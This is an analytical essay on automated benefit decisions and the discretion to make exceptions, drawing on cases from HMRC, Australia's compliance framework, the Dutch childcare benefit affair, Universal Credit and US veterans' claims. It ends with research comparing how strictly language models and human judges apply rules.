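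HMRC knew about most of these limits. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still employed in the UK, which removed 13% of the matches under investigation. For the rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It considered the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The search period also grew from one year to five without anybody planning it, so the match could flag a parent for an absence that ended before her child was born. For travel to most European countries, the letter HMRC sent ran to 14 pages and contained more than 70 questions.

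HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants as soon as it opened their cases. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 38% were ineligible. Another 59% were eligible or had passed a payroll check that HMRC hurriedly reintroduced, and the remaining cases were still open. HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend. That may be correct in law, but staff who rely on the same incomplete record will tend to repeat its mistakes.

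The pilot's results should have been questioned more. HMRC found 61% of the suspended claims ineligible and took this as support for suspending payments immediately, but 1,411 of the 3,656 families whose payments it had stopped were eligible. On those figures, immediate suspension is the better policy only if wrongly stopping a month's benefit does less than about 1.6 times the harm of wrongly paying it. The 61% may also be too high, since HMRC ended the benefit of people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been living in Britain all along.

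The travel data can still be useful. The auditors report estimated savings of £60 million from the first rollout and urge HMRC to keep trying new methods. The payroll check suggests how to use such data, because a record can be much stronger evidence for one conclusion than for its opposite. Wages from a British job are a good sign that someone lives in Britain, but a lack of recorded wages proves little, because payroll records don't cover the self-employed.

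### Faces and fingerprints

The Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles used face-recognition software to look for people who held licences under more than one name. In 2011 the Registry revoked John Gass's driving licence because the software had flagged his photograph as too similar to another driver's, the *Boston Globe* reported. He had to prove his identity to officials before he got it back.

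The legal question was whether one person held two identities, and the stand-in was how closely two photographs resembled each other. This stand-in is unreliable in large databases. If software wrongly matched two strangers only once in a million comparisons, checking one driver's picture against four million others would still produce about four false matches on average. A match is a sensible reason for an official to compare the two files, but it is too weak to justify revoking a licence before anyone has spoken to the driver.

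Fingerprints raise a different problem, because the error is often a failure to find a match. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, poor households buy subsidised food from ration shops, and some of the food disappears before it reaches them. The state began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, the national identity system. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change in a randomised experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries, which makes its effect much easier to isolate than in Indiana.

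The check alone did not reduce the amount of food that went missing. It made collecting rations slightly harder for the average beneficiary, and people who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits, although their entitlement had not changed. The state later used the transaction records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Losses then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food beneficiaries received. The evidence on this second stage is weaker because it relies on the timing of the reform rather than random assignment.

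### Medical bills in place of fitness for work

American states are choosing a stand-in of this kind now. A 2025 federal law requires 44 states to impose work requirements on many adults in Medicaid, starting on 1 January 2027 or sooner if a state prefers. People who are "medically frail" are exempt, and KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) lists the five groups this covers:

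- people who are blind or disabled
- people whose disability limits basic daily activities
- people with a substance use disorder
- people with a disabling mental disorder
- people with a serious or complex medical condition

Most states planned to find these people in claims data, according to KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*. Claims data are essentially the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to Medicaid, with a code for each diagnosis or treatment.

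Then on 1 June 2026 the federal agency in charge issued a rule under which a person qualifies only if she belongs to one of the five groups and also has a condition that significantly impairs her ability to work or do other qualifying activities, such as volunteering. A diagnosis alone is no longer enough. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, in *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026), and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026) both expect fewer people to qualify as a result.

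The rule therefore widened the gap between the legal fact and the data a few months before the deadline. A bill shows that someone received care, but not whether she can stand at a till for six hours. States may try to close the gap with scores for how severe an illness is, or by combining diagnoses with hospital stays, prescriptions and equipment such as wheelchairs. These measures are still only indirect evidence of whether someone can work, and the rule gives little detail on how to set the thresholds.

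Some people will hardly appear in the data. New applicants have no Medicaid bills yet, doctors don't code conditions consistently, and KFF expects functional limits and behavioural health conditions to be particularly hard to identify. States must also ignore data older than 12 months. The state could miss the woman with the permanent spinal injury after a year in which she needed little treatment for it, and it would still have to verify her status every year.

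Not using the data would probably make things worse. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2026) finds that checking existing records without asking enrollees for anything is the most effective way to keep eligible people covered. The obvious alternative, doctors' certificates, worked badly in New Hampshire's earlier scheme, where many primary care doctors resisted signing forms declaring that their patients could not work.

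States would do best to use claims data to grant the exemption and never as evidence against it. The federal rule partly supports this, because it requires states to check the data before asking the person for evidence. The Center for Health Care Strategies' *Data and Analytic Approaches for Medical Frailty Exemptions* advises states to ask screening questions when people enrol, use data at renewal, and request documents only where the data are not enough. During 2027, states may also accept the person's own statement if they have no reliable information. From 2028, they may do so only once in an enrolment period, which will matter most to people whose conditions rarely appear in claims.

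Penalties may push states the other way. According to KFF, auditors can examine the lists of medical codes a state uses, and the state risks a financial penalty if it exempts people on little evidence. A cautious official could respond by setting the thresholds high, and sick people would then have to prove their case.

Even data that the state already holds may not reach the decision. *'I just wanted to give up'*, a KFF Health News article, describes a disabled woman in Michigan who was refused Medicaid. The lawyer who got the refusal overturned said the state's system had failed to register her disability. The state and Deloitte, which runs the system, deny any systemic fault. Her case can't settle that dispute, but a state could look for the same failure by testing its new software on the records of people it already knows to be disabled.

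### What to check first

An agency can test a stand-in before it affects anyone. It takes a random sample of past cases where better evidence, such as dated payslips, has established the true answer, and counts how often the stand-in gives a different one. The Australian government could have done this with recipients whose fortnightly earnings it had already confirmed with employers. The true answers must come from outside the process being tested. If the agency counts everyone who did not answer its letter as ineligible, the error rate it measures will depend partly on how many people answer letters.

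The sample also needs to be large enough. If a stand-in is wrong for 1% of people, a test of 300 cases has about a 5% chance of showing no errors (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). In a scheme the size of Robodebt, 1% would be more than 4,000 people. The result also holds only for the process the agency tested, so HMRC's pilot stopped being a good guide once the payroll check moved and the search period grew.

An overall error rate can hide a group for whom the stand-in hardly works, like the Jharkhand households without a linked identity number. Measuring by group also keeps corrections from being broader than necessary. When HMRC restarted its checks in March 2026, it left out all Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled abroad. It then found that those who had gone anywhere other than Ireland were ineligible about as often as claimants elsewhere in the UK, and from April it excluded only those who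 had travelled to Ireland.

Even good stand-in data will produce some innocent mismatches, so the agency should ask the person to explain each one. Michigan's unemployment agency instead used software that turned mismatches into findings of fraud. Swedish student aid offers a better model. *The Automated Welfare State* describes case officers there who explained a discrepancy to students and let them correct it immediately. HMRC now gives claimants at least a month to answer before it suspends anything, and asks most of them far fewer questions.

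Asking claimants to confirm their eligibility carries risks. HMRC suspects that the share of ineligible claims fell after the pilot because it had started letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and some of those people may have been abroad. An agency can reduce the risks by asking for evidence that is easy to supply if the claim is true, such as a recent bank statement, and by continuing to pay until it has an answer.

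It must also decide what to do when a person does not reply. The Royal Commission recommended that the benefits agency record on a person's file any circumstances likely to affect her ability to respond. That would help the woman in hospital only if somebody had told the agency where she was, so an official should try to reach her another way before treating her silence as a reply.

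## Keeping exceptions and discretion in the system

Reaching the woman in hospital helps her only if the official can then keep her payment running. He needs the legal power to do that and software that lets him use it. In Australia, parliament created a power to spare people a penalty, but the agencies never built it into their system. In the Netherlands, the tax authority and the courts read the law as if it left no room for leniency. In Britain, ministers wrote a rigid rule about income and defended it partly by saying that the software would be expensive to change.

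### From "must" to "may" in Australia

Since 2018, unemployed Australians have had to apply for jobs, attend appointments and meet other "mutual obligations", or face penalties under the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy. Contracted employment services supervise most job seekers, and Services Australia pays the benefit and decides on financial penalties.

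Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review for the department, describes how the penalties build up. A person who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits in six months, and two reviews of whether she can meet the scheme's requirements, she enters the "penalty zone". There, a first failure costs her one week's payment, a second costs two weeks' and a third ends the payment. She must then wait four weeks and apply again.

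Under the statute in force until April 2022, the government "must" impose the penalty if she had no reasonable excuse. A Services Australia official looked into the excuse. If the official accepted it, the payment continued. If not, the official recorded the failure and the software cancelled the payment at once. The immediate cancellation matched the law, which left nothing to decide once the official had rejected the excuse.

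An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may". The government's explanatory memorandum said that officials could now withhold a penalty that would have no practical effect or was not the appropriate response. It gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. The process should now have had three steps:

1. An official decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse.
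2. If she had none, the official decides whether cancelling her payment is appropriate in her circumstances.
3. The software cancels the payment only if the official has decided that it should.

The agencies never added the second step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the software kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure, and that the officials did not consider the new question either. The law now allowed an official to find no excuse and still leave the payment alone, but the software could not produce that result. An official who thought the penalty too harsh could presumably have prevented it only by recording an excuse the person did not have, much as Ontario's caseworkers chose their entries to get the right outcome.

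According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, 964 people had lost their payments in this way by 4 July 2024. Some lost them twice, so there were 985 cancellations in total. The figure of 9,642 that has appeared in print is 964 with a footnote number attached. Another 45 people had payments cancelled automatically after that date, under a separate provision.

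The 985 cancellations averaged about 36 a month. An official had already investigated each case, so automating this step saved only the very small effort of asking that official one more question.

### Why nobody caught it

DEWR's policy team wrote the instructions for the amendment, and its legal team turned them into a draft. The policy team knew that the system cancelled payments automatically and assumed that the lawyers knew this too. The lawyers knew what the new wording would require and assumed that the policy team also understood it. They later told the Ombudsman that they had never designed the wording to support automated decisions.

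Services Australia came closest to finding the problem. In April 2021, about a month before the bill went to parliament, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting to discuss its questions was critically important. The two agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not to change them, and that it understood there would be no effect on Services Australia. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia had worked out for itself what the change would do.

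DEWR's position had some support. Services Australia sometimes accepted an excuse shortly after a cancellation and restored the payment immediately, and the amendment was partly meant to give that practice a firmer legal basis. The explanatory memorandum also said that no change in process was expected. But the same memorandum described a much wider power, and the words parliament enacted don't limit it to late excuses. When the drafting record supports both a narrow and a wide reading, an agency can't safely rely on the one that saves it work.

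The quality checks failed because they were based on the same mistake. DEWR tested whether its software followed its business rules, but nobody had changed those rules to match the statute. Services Australia checked whether decisions had a basis in legislation, but it believed that automatic cancellations had one. Services Australia's contract with DEWR also required it to supply case studies of penalties on request, but the Ombudsman doubts that these would have helped. More checks of the same kind would not have found the mistake, because finding it required rereading the statute.

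In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a different matter questioned whether the cancellations were lawful. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman is unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but thinks it had enough information to do so once it received the March draft. That seems right, because pausing lawful cancellations would only have let some people escape a four-week penalty for a while. Carrying on left people with no income for four weeks, on authority DEWR had good reason to doubt.

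### What the missing decision was worth

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examines who lost their payments and how the department tried to put things right. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or a recent traumatic breakup.

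DEWR staff reviewed the cancellations to decide whether each person would have kept their payment if someone had used the discretion lawfully, and DEWR offered compensation only to those who would have. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, about two-thirds, and 604 had received an average of about A$1,445.

Those 651 cases are the closest available measure of what the missing step would have achieved. They suggest that most of the people who lost their payments should have kept them, even though none had an excuse that officials accepted. The measure is rough because staff reviewing their own department's unlawful decisions under an ombudsman's scrutiny may be more lenient than staff deciding new cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also rejects the test as a basis for compensation, because all the cancellations were unlawful and people disputing a refusal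 had to produce evidence from up to three years earlier.

The second report also found that employment services gave Services Australia too little information about people's circumstances. Adding a decision to the process therefore solves only part of the problem, because an official who is allowed to spare someone a penalty also needs to know the relevant facts, such as that the person was homeless that month.

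The government announced A$44 million in its December 2025 budget update to repair the system, largely for human decision-makers (The Point, 2026). In August 2026 the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until the necessary safeguards were in place, which he expected in early 2027.

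A different kind of cancellation resumed on 26 October 2026, for people whose payments are on hold and who don't get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. The software had counted the four weeks from the wrong date, which gave people two days too few. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* explains that the department corrected the dates and improved the notices before restarting these cancellations. A software correction can fix this kind of error, but not a process in which nobody exercises judgement.

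Welfare groups opposed the restart. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under these rules in a single year. If that is right, having an official consider each cancellation would take far more staff than considering the 36 cases a month under the persistent-failure rule.

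The April 2022 fault may also have affected more than the 964. DEWR has identified 8,659 instances since then, affecting 8,546 people, in which it may not have validly decided on penalties for "unemployment failures", such as losing a job through misconduct.

### The Dutch childcare benefit

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can get an allowance that covers most of the cost, and they pay the rest. The tax authority pays the allowance in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends. For about a decade, it demanded the whole year's allowance back from many parents who could not show that they had paid their full share.

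Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covers €11,000 and the mother should pay €1,000. She can prove that she paid €800. If the authority sets the allowance in proportion to the costs she has proved, she must repay €183. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she must repay the full €11,000. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom were left with debts they could not pay, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

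Ranchordás is partly right to present the affair as an example of what automated application of the law does to vulnerable people. But the all-or-nothing demand did not come from the software, and several institutions could have prevented it.

Under the Dutch benefits act of 2005, a recipient owed the full amount of a recovery. The act had no hardship clause, although general Dutch tax law did. The childcare act tied the allowance to the costs of childcare, but it did not explicitly deny the whole allowance to a parent who proved most, but not all, of her costs.

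Officials at the tax authority chose the harsh reading, kept to it, and went beyond it. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they stopped the allowance of all the parents who used it, before establishing whether any particular parent had done anything wrong. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised this treatment of 232 families. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

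The highest court for these cases, a division of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years. On 23 October 2019 it reversed its position. It held that the law did not require the authority to cancel the whole allowance when a parent had proved only part of her costs, and that the authority had to weigh the consequences before recovering the money. The relevant wording of the law had not changed, so the authority could arguably have been lenient all along. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict approach for too long.

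A learned model helped choose which applications staff would check. One of its risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which was discriminatory and affected who came under suspicion. Once staff found a gap in a parent's papers, the amount she had to repay depended on how the office read the law, not on the model. An office without computers that read the law the same way would have demanded the same €11,000.

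A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed parliament, the government and the courts. In the same year, parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits act and provided for proportionate recovery. The court had already found room for some leniency, so the leniency the clause allows matters less than the fact that officials can no longer say the law gives them no choice.

### Two pay days in one month

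Britain's Universal Credit falls as earnings rise. The software calculates each award for a one-month "assessment period", which starts on the same day each month, set by the date of the person's first claim. It counts all the wages the person receives in that period, but subtracts a "work allowance" first if they have children or a limited capacity for work.

Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers got their wages at the end of each month. When pay day fell on a weekend or bank holiday, their employers paid them a little earlier, which could put two months' wages into one assessment period and none into the next.

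A hypothetical claimant earns £1,000 a month. Her maximum award is £1,200, the first £300 of her earnings doesn't count, and each further pound reduces the award by 60 pence. Her assessment periods begin on the last day of the month. Her employer pays her on 30 April as usual, but 31 May is a Sunday, so her next wages arrive on Friday 29 May.

| | Period starting 30 April | Period starting 31 May | Total award |
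|---|---|---|---|
| One month's wages counted in each period | £780 | £780 | £1,560 |
| Wages counted on the day she received them | £180 | £1,200 | £1,380 |

She loses £180 because she can use the work allowance only once in two months. She also has to live on £180 of benefit in one period and gets £1,200 in the next, although nothing about her job has changed. A colleague with the same wage and rent who happened to claim mid-month would lose nothing.

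The women won in the High Court, which read the regulations as allowing the department to attribute wages to the month in which a person earned them. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Johnson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), holding that the regulations did count both payments, so the software was applying the law correctly. But it also held that the minister had acted irrationally, in the legal sense that no reasonable minister would have refused to make an exception for this problem. The refusal had arbitrary effects and made work pay less, contrary to one of the scheme's main purposes.

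The department had argued that Universal Credit depended on automation, that an exception would be expensive to build, and that it would be hard to say where exceptions should stop. The expense was real, but the department would pay to change its software once, while tens of thousands of claimants stood to lose money repeatedly. If cost were decisive, an agency could also protect a bad rule from challenge by building it into software that is hard to change. Regulations of November 2020 now let the department move one of two monthly payments that fall in the same assessment period into a different one.

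### Four repairs compared

An agency can keep exceptions in an automated system with a hardship clause or with an exception flag, a mark that makes the software pass a case to an official. A hold stops an adverse decision from taking effect until an official has considered it. A legal-change checklist requires the agency to compare its software with the law whenever the law changes. These measures fix different failures, so an agency that picks the wrong one may spend a lot of money without helping anyone.

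| | Australian cancellations | Dutch childcare benefit | British pay days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship clause | Parliament had in effect already given one, and nobody used it | Would have removed the argument that the law left no choice | A poor fit, because the same people would need to ask again and again |
| Exception flag | Would probably have missed most people who deserved leniency | Could have picked out demands far larger than the unproved costs | A good fit, because two monthly wages in one period show up in payroll data |
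| Hold | The best fit, at about 36 cases a month | Little use while officials and courts believed they had no choice | Would have delayed payments for no benefit |
| Legal-change checklist | Would have exposed the missing decision in 2022 | Useful after the judgment of October 2019 | No use, because the software matched the regulations |

In Australia, a flag based on recorded vulnerabilities would have missed well over half of the people who deserved to keep their payments, even if everyone it picked out was deserving. Only 24% of the people affected had a recorded vulnerability, but DEWR's own review found in favour of about two-thirds of all those affected. A flag works better when it depends on the sums of money in the case, as it could have in the Dutch affair. The agency could have told its software to refer any recovery of more than, say, three times the unproved costs.

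Payments have to continue during a hold, while the official decides, or the hold itself penalizes the person. In the Australian penalty zone, the system automatically suspends a payment as soon as someone misses an obligation, so she has to argue her case without that income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that people ideally have five days to respond before a suspension. A hold also depends on officials thinking about each case, and experiments with reviewers give some reason to doubt that they will.

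### Keeping the software in step with the law

The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the two Australian agencies give all their staff a guide to who does what when a law changes, including who must check that automated systems still comply. They have since agreed a protocol on these roles, according to Duggan. It should help, since confusion over roles was part of the trouble. But Services Australia did ask the right question in 2021, and DEWR answered with an assurance about what the bill was intended to do. A checklist would do more good if it asked for evidence that a reassuring email can't supply:

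- List every result that the new wording allows, and run a test case through the system that reaches each one. In 2022 this would have failed on "no excuse, but no cancellation".
- Treat a switch between "must" and "may" as a change to the software until a lawyer who has watched the system make a decision says otherwise.
- Change the staff guidance and the letters along with the code. Services Australia was still warning people in February 2025 that their next failure might end their payment, seven months after DEWR had paused those cancellations.
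- Name the official who can pause the affected decisions, and state in advance how much legal doubt is enough to do so.
- Go through the list again after an important judgment, since courts can change what a rule means without changing its words.

An agency can apply the first test to old and new laws with few resources. The test would show whether the system lets officials use their discretion, but not how they should use it.

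An agency can also leave a legal duty to protect people from its software unmet for years. The Australian act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards on matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias, but set no deadline. According to DEWR, it consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years after the act, and was still considering the replies. A legislature that wants such safeguards could make the automated power depend on them, so that software cannot cancel anything until they exist.

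### Do exceptions bring back unequal treatment?

Every power to make exceptions lets officials' preferences influence decisions again, as when the Dutch student grants office gave a girl less money because she could sew. Discretion to spare people a penalty can do the same, even if officials only use it kindly, because it will tend to benefit people who write a good letter, know an adviser or remind the official of a relative.

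But applying one rule to everybody doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Under the all-or-nothing approach, a mother who lacked proof for €200 owed the same sum as someone who had invented the childcare. Under Universal Credit, women with the same job and the same rent got different awards because they had claimed on different days. Treating like cases alike requires a rule that accounts for the differences that matter, and when it doesn't, somebody needs the power to consider them.

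The Australian figures don't prove this reply, although the step that fell so heavily on First Nations people involved no discretion. Before the software cancelled anything, staff at the employment services had decided whether each person's reasons for missing an appointment were good enough. Deloitte cites an analysis in which these services started more than 85% of all compliance actions, and warns that they could apply the rules inconsistently. Much of the inequality may therefore have come from human discretion earlier in the process. The automatic step passed that inequality on, and nobody at the end of the process could correct it.

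Discretion can cause unequal treatment or correct it, so an agency has to find out which is happening. It can require a short written reason for each exception, check whether different officials decide the same cases alike, and compare how often different groups get leniency. If officials keep making the same exception, the agency can ask for a general rule, which also covers people who never asked for an exception. The British regulations of November 2020 introduced such a rule for monthly pay days.

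A new rule also creates borderline cases. In *Pantellerisco* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered a single mother who worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, enough in principle to exempt her from a cap on her benefits. Her employer paid her every four weeks instead of every month, so in most assessment periods her wages fell just short of the monthly threshold and the cap applied. This time the court let the rule stand. It thought her problem was harder than Johnson's to separate from the design of the scheme, and left the choice to the minister. A hardship clause would have let an official help her without a new rule for everyone paid every four weeks.

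## Using human reviewers and language models for judgement

A hold lets an official stop a bad decision, but the official may still approve it without thinking. Some agencies are considering language models, either to advise officials or to do some of their reading. Inspectors have measured how well officials override software, but not how often they accept a result they should have changed. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether language models can interpret a rule beyond its literal wording.

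### Overrides at the US veterans' agency

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), pays disability compensation to almost six million people. Its staff decide claims in a system that calculates ratings and start dates and warns them when a decision seems to break a regulation. Staff can override a calculation or a warning if they enter a justification. *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026), by the VA's Office of Inspector General, checked a sample of 244 overrides and projected the results to about 50,800 made between April and September 2024.

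| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Sampled | Estimated unwarranted | Estimated warranted but badly justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that one symptom counts under two diagnoses ("pyramiding") | 25,949 | 61 | 4,679 | 4,679 |
| Warning against another medical examination | 664 | 137 | 482 | 16 |
| Calculated disability rating | 12,608 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt to consider extra payment for housebound veterans | 11,371 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
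| Calculated start date | 162 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In one unwarranted override, a staff member counted the same foot pain towards both flat feet and plantar fasciitis, causing an overpayment of about $3,700. In another, a veteran kept a 100% rating that should have dropped to 10% after six months, which cost about $16,000.

By these estimates, about nine in ten overrides were warranted, so staff were mostly correcting the software. But the review counted an override as warranted if it agreed with regulations, policy or procedure. It therefore shows that officials corrected decisions that didn't follow the rules, but not that anyone departed from a rule because the result would defeat its purpose.

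Some of the estimates are also unreliable. Even if a quarter of all housebound overrides were unwarranted, a sample of ten would have about a 6% chance of including no unwarranted ones. The inspectors found that all 24 of the rating overrides they checked were good, but VBA's own staff, in an exercise that focused on disability ratings, judged only about 64% of the overrides they reviewed to be accurate. If 64% were the true rate for rating overrides, the chance of finding 24 good ones out of 24 would be about one in 45,000, so the two groups almost certainly used different standards or looked at different kinds of case.

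The software requires a justification for every override, but VBA had published no guidance on what a justification must contain, so there was no common standard to use. When the inspectors asked, VBA said that a justification should explain how the action has a "correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis", which is still vague. All 31 staff members who discussed this with the inspectors agreed that guidance would help.

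VBA had also stopped checking overrides routinely. It gave this job to its quality teams in January 2018, dropped the procedures in February 2019 and removed the duty in July 2020. Lists of overrides had been hard to produce, and most overrides had turned out to be correct. One office still had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review, in a tool that some staff didn't know existed. Some staff assumed they were overriding correctly because nobody had told them otherwise. VBA accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations and plans to restart the reviews by the end of 2026.

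### The overrides nobody made

The inspectors sampled only cases where somebody disagreed with the software, so they could not count the cases where staff accepted a wrong result. This is the mistake that would harm the woman in hospital, because she loses her payment when an official approves the stop. It could also be more common than unwarranted overrides. If staff had accepted 500,000 results in those six months and 2% were wrong (both figures are invented), they would have missed 10,000 necessary overrides, about twice the number of unwarranted ones they made.

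The override rate doesn't show what share of the software's errors officials catch. If officials override 2% of results, the software may be wrong 2% of the time and they may catch every error, or it may be wrong 10% of the time and they may catch one error in five. An agency can find out by having experts recheck a random sample of accepted results. It can also slip invented cases with known faults into the officials' work and count how many they catch, much as airports test their X-ray screeners with images of fake weapons.

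### Do officials trust software too much?

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made a hypothetical staffing decision about teachers. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments.

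This is only partly reassuring. The comparison measures extra trust in machines, so it would not detect officials who defer too readily to any score that looks authoritative. The participants also had the contrary information in front of them, whereas officials at work often have to look for it. That may be why the earlier Dutch research on expert systems found civil servants relying too much on incomplete support.

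Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefit affair, which had recently been in the news, had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. Alternatively, civil servants may never have had the bias.

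Selective adherence could lead to discrimination even if the software treats everyone alike, because officials would correct wrong refusals for some people and not others. Logging overrides and comparing them by group would reveal this.

### When a summary replaces the file

The VA introduced Automated Decision Support for certain medical conditions in December 2021. The tool collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. It also checks whether the evidence is sufficient and orders another medical examination if it isn't. An employee then decides the claim, using the summary as a reference. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, a VA official said that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

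Even if that is true, it may not be much of a check, because someone who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, a November 2026 investigation by the Arizona newsroom The Beam, describes a veteran whose asthma claim the VA denied without an asthma examination. The appeals board found "significant discrepancies" between the automated summary and his service treatment records, and sent the claim back. Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often misses details or fails to extract critical evidence.

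The VA counted about 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021 and more than 329,000 in 2026. It denies that the tool causes errors and says that more turn up because four times as many veterans now ask for a senior reviewer to look at their denial. The extra requests could explain most of the fivefold rise, but not why these reviewers sent back 35% of decisions in 2026, compared with 23% in 2021.

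Even so, the figures don't show that the tool is to blame. They don't separate automated mistakes from human ones, and the 2022 PACT Act brought in many new claims based on exposure to toxic substances. The VA counts these errors only when a veteran appeals, so the true number is probably higher. The tool reached some offices and conditions before others, so the VA could get a much better answer by using its own records to compare changes in their error rates, as Wu and Meyer did with Indiana's counties. It should do this soon, because it plans to use the tool on 90% of all claims by the end of 2027.

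### Judges, students and language models

A language model could in principle read the whole file every time. It is less clear whether the model would notice when a rule fails to serve its purpose. Much of the research on this compares models with judges.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as was also true of law students. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, but none worked.

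*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested newer models on the technical question of which state's law applies when a car accident happens in one state and a court in another hears the case. Some versions of the case used a fixed rule and others a more flexible standard. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct answer every time. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture by Posner.

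In the second experiment, Posner and Saran counted departures from the law as errors, though they noted that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. They don't conclude that the models are better judges. In the lecture, Posner pointed out that law students are rigid in the same way and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, acknowledges that a strict model could be valuable where emotion might cloud judgement. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubt there are many such cases.

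Decisions that sympathy should not affect may be more common in a benefits office than in an appeal court. An official deciding whether a claimant's income is below €1,000, for example, should not be swayed by how likeable she is. Sympathy is also a poor guide to a rule's purpose, since a tax inspector who waived penalties for charming taxpayers would not be serving the aims of the tax code. So the fact that the defendant's character did not affect GPT-4o's decisions doesn't show that the model would miss a result that defeats a rule's purpose.

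In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The cases set a legal rule against what justice seemed to require. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Requiring reasons made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

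Katz and Zamir intend their method for questions where no single answer can be shown to be correct. They consider the models' greater consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its shortcomings. For an agency, the models' sensitivity to instructions matters at least as much as their consistency. If one sentence in a prompt can switch a model from ignoring hardship to ignoring the rule, whoever writes that sentence is making policy for every claimant, just as the system designers did in the Dutch student grants office.

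### A test that separates letter from purpose

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025, revised August 2026) varied independently whether a person violated a rule's text and whether they violated its purpose. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man who brings his well-trained guide dog violates the text but not the purpose, while a customer who brings a naughty pet monkey violates the purpose but not the text. In the other versions, the person violates both or neither. Participants said how far they agreed that the person "broke the rule".

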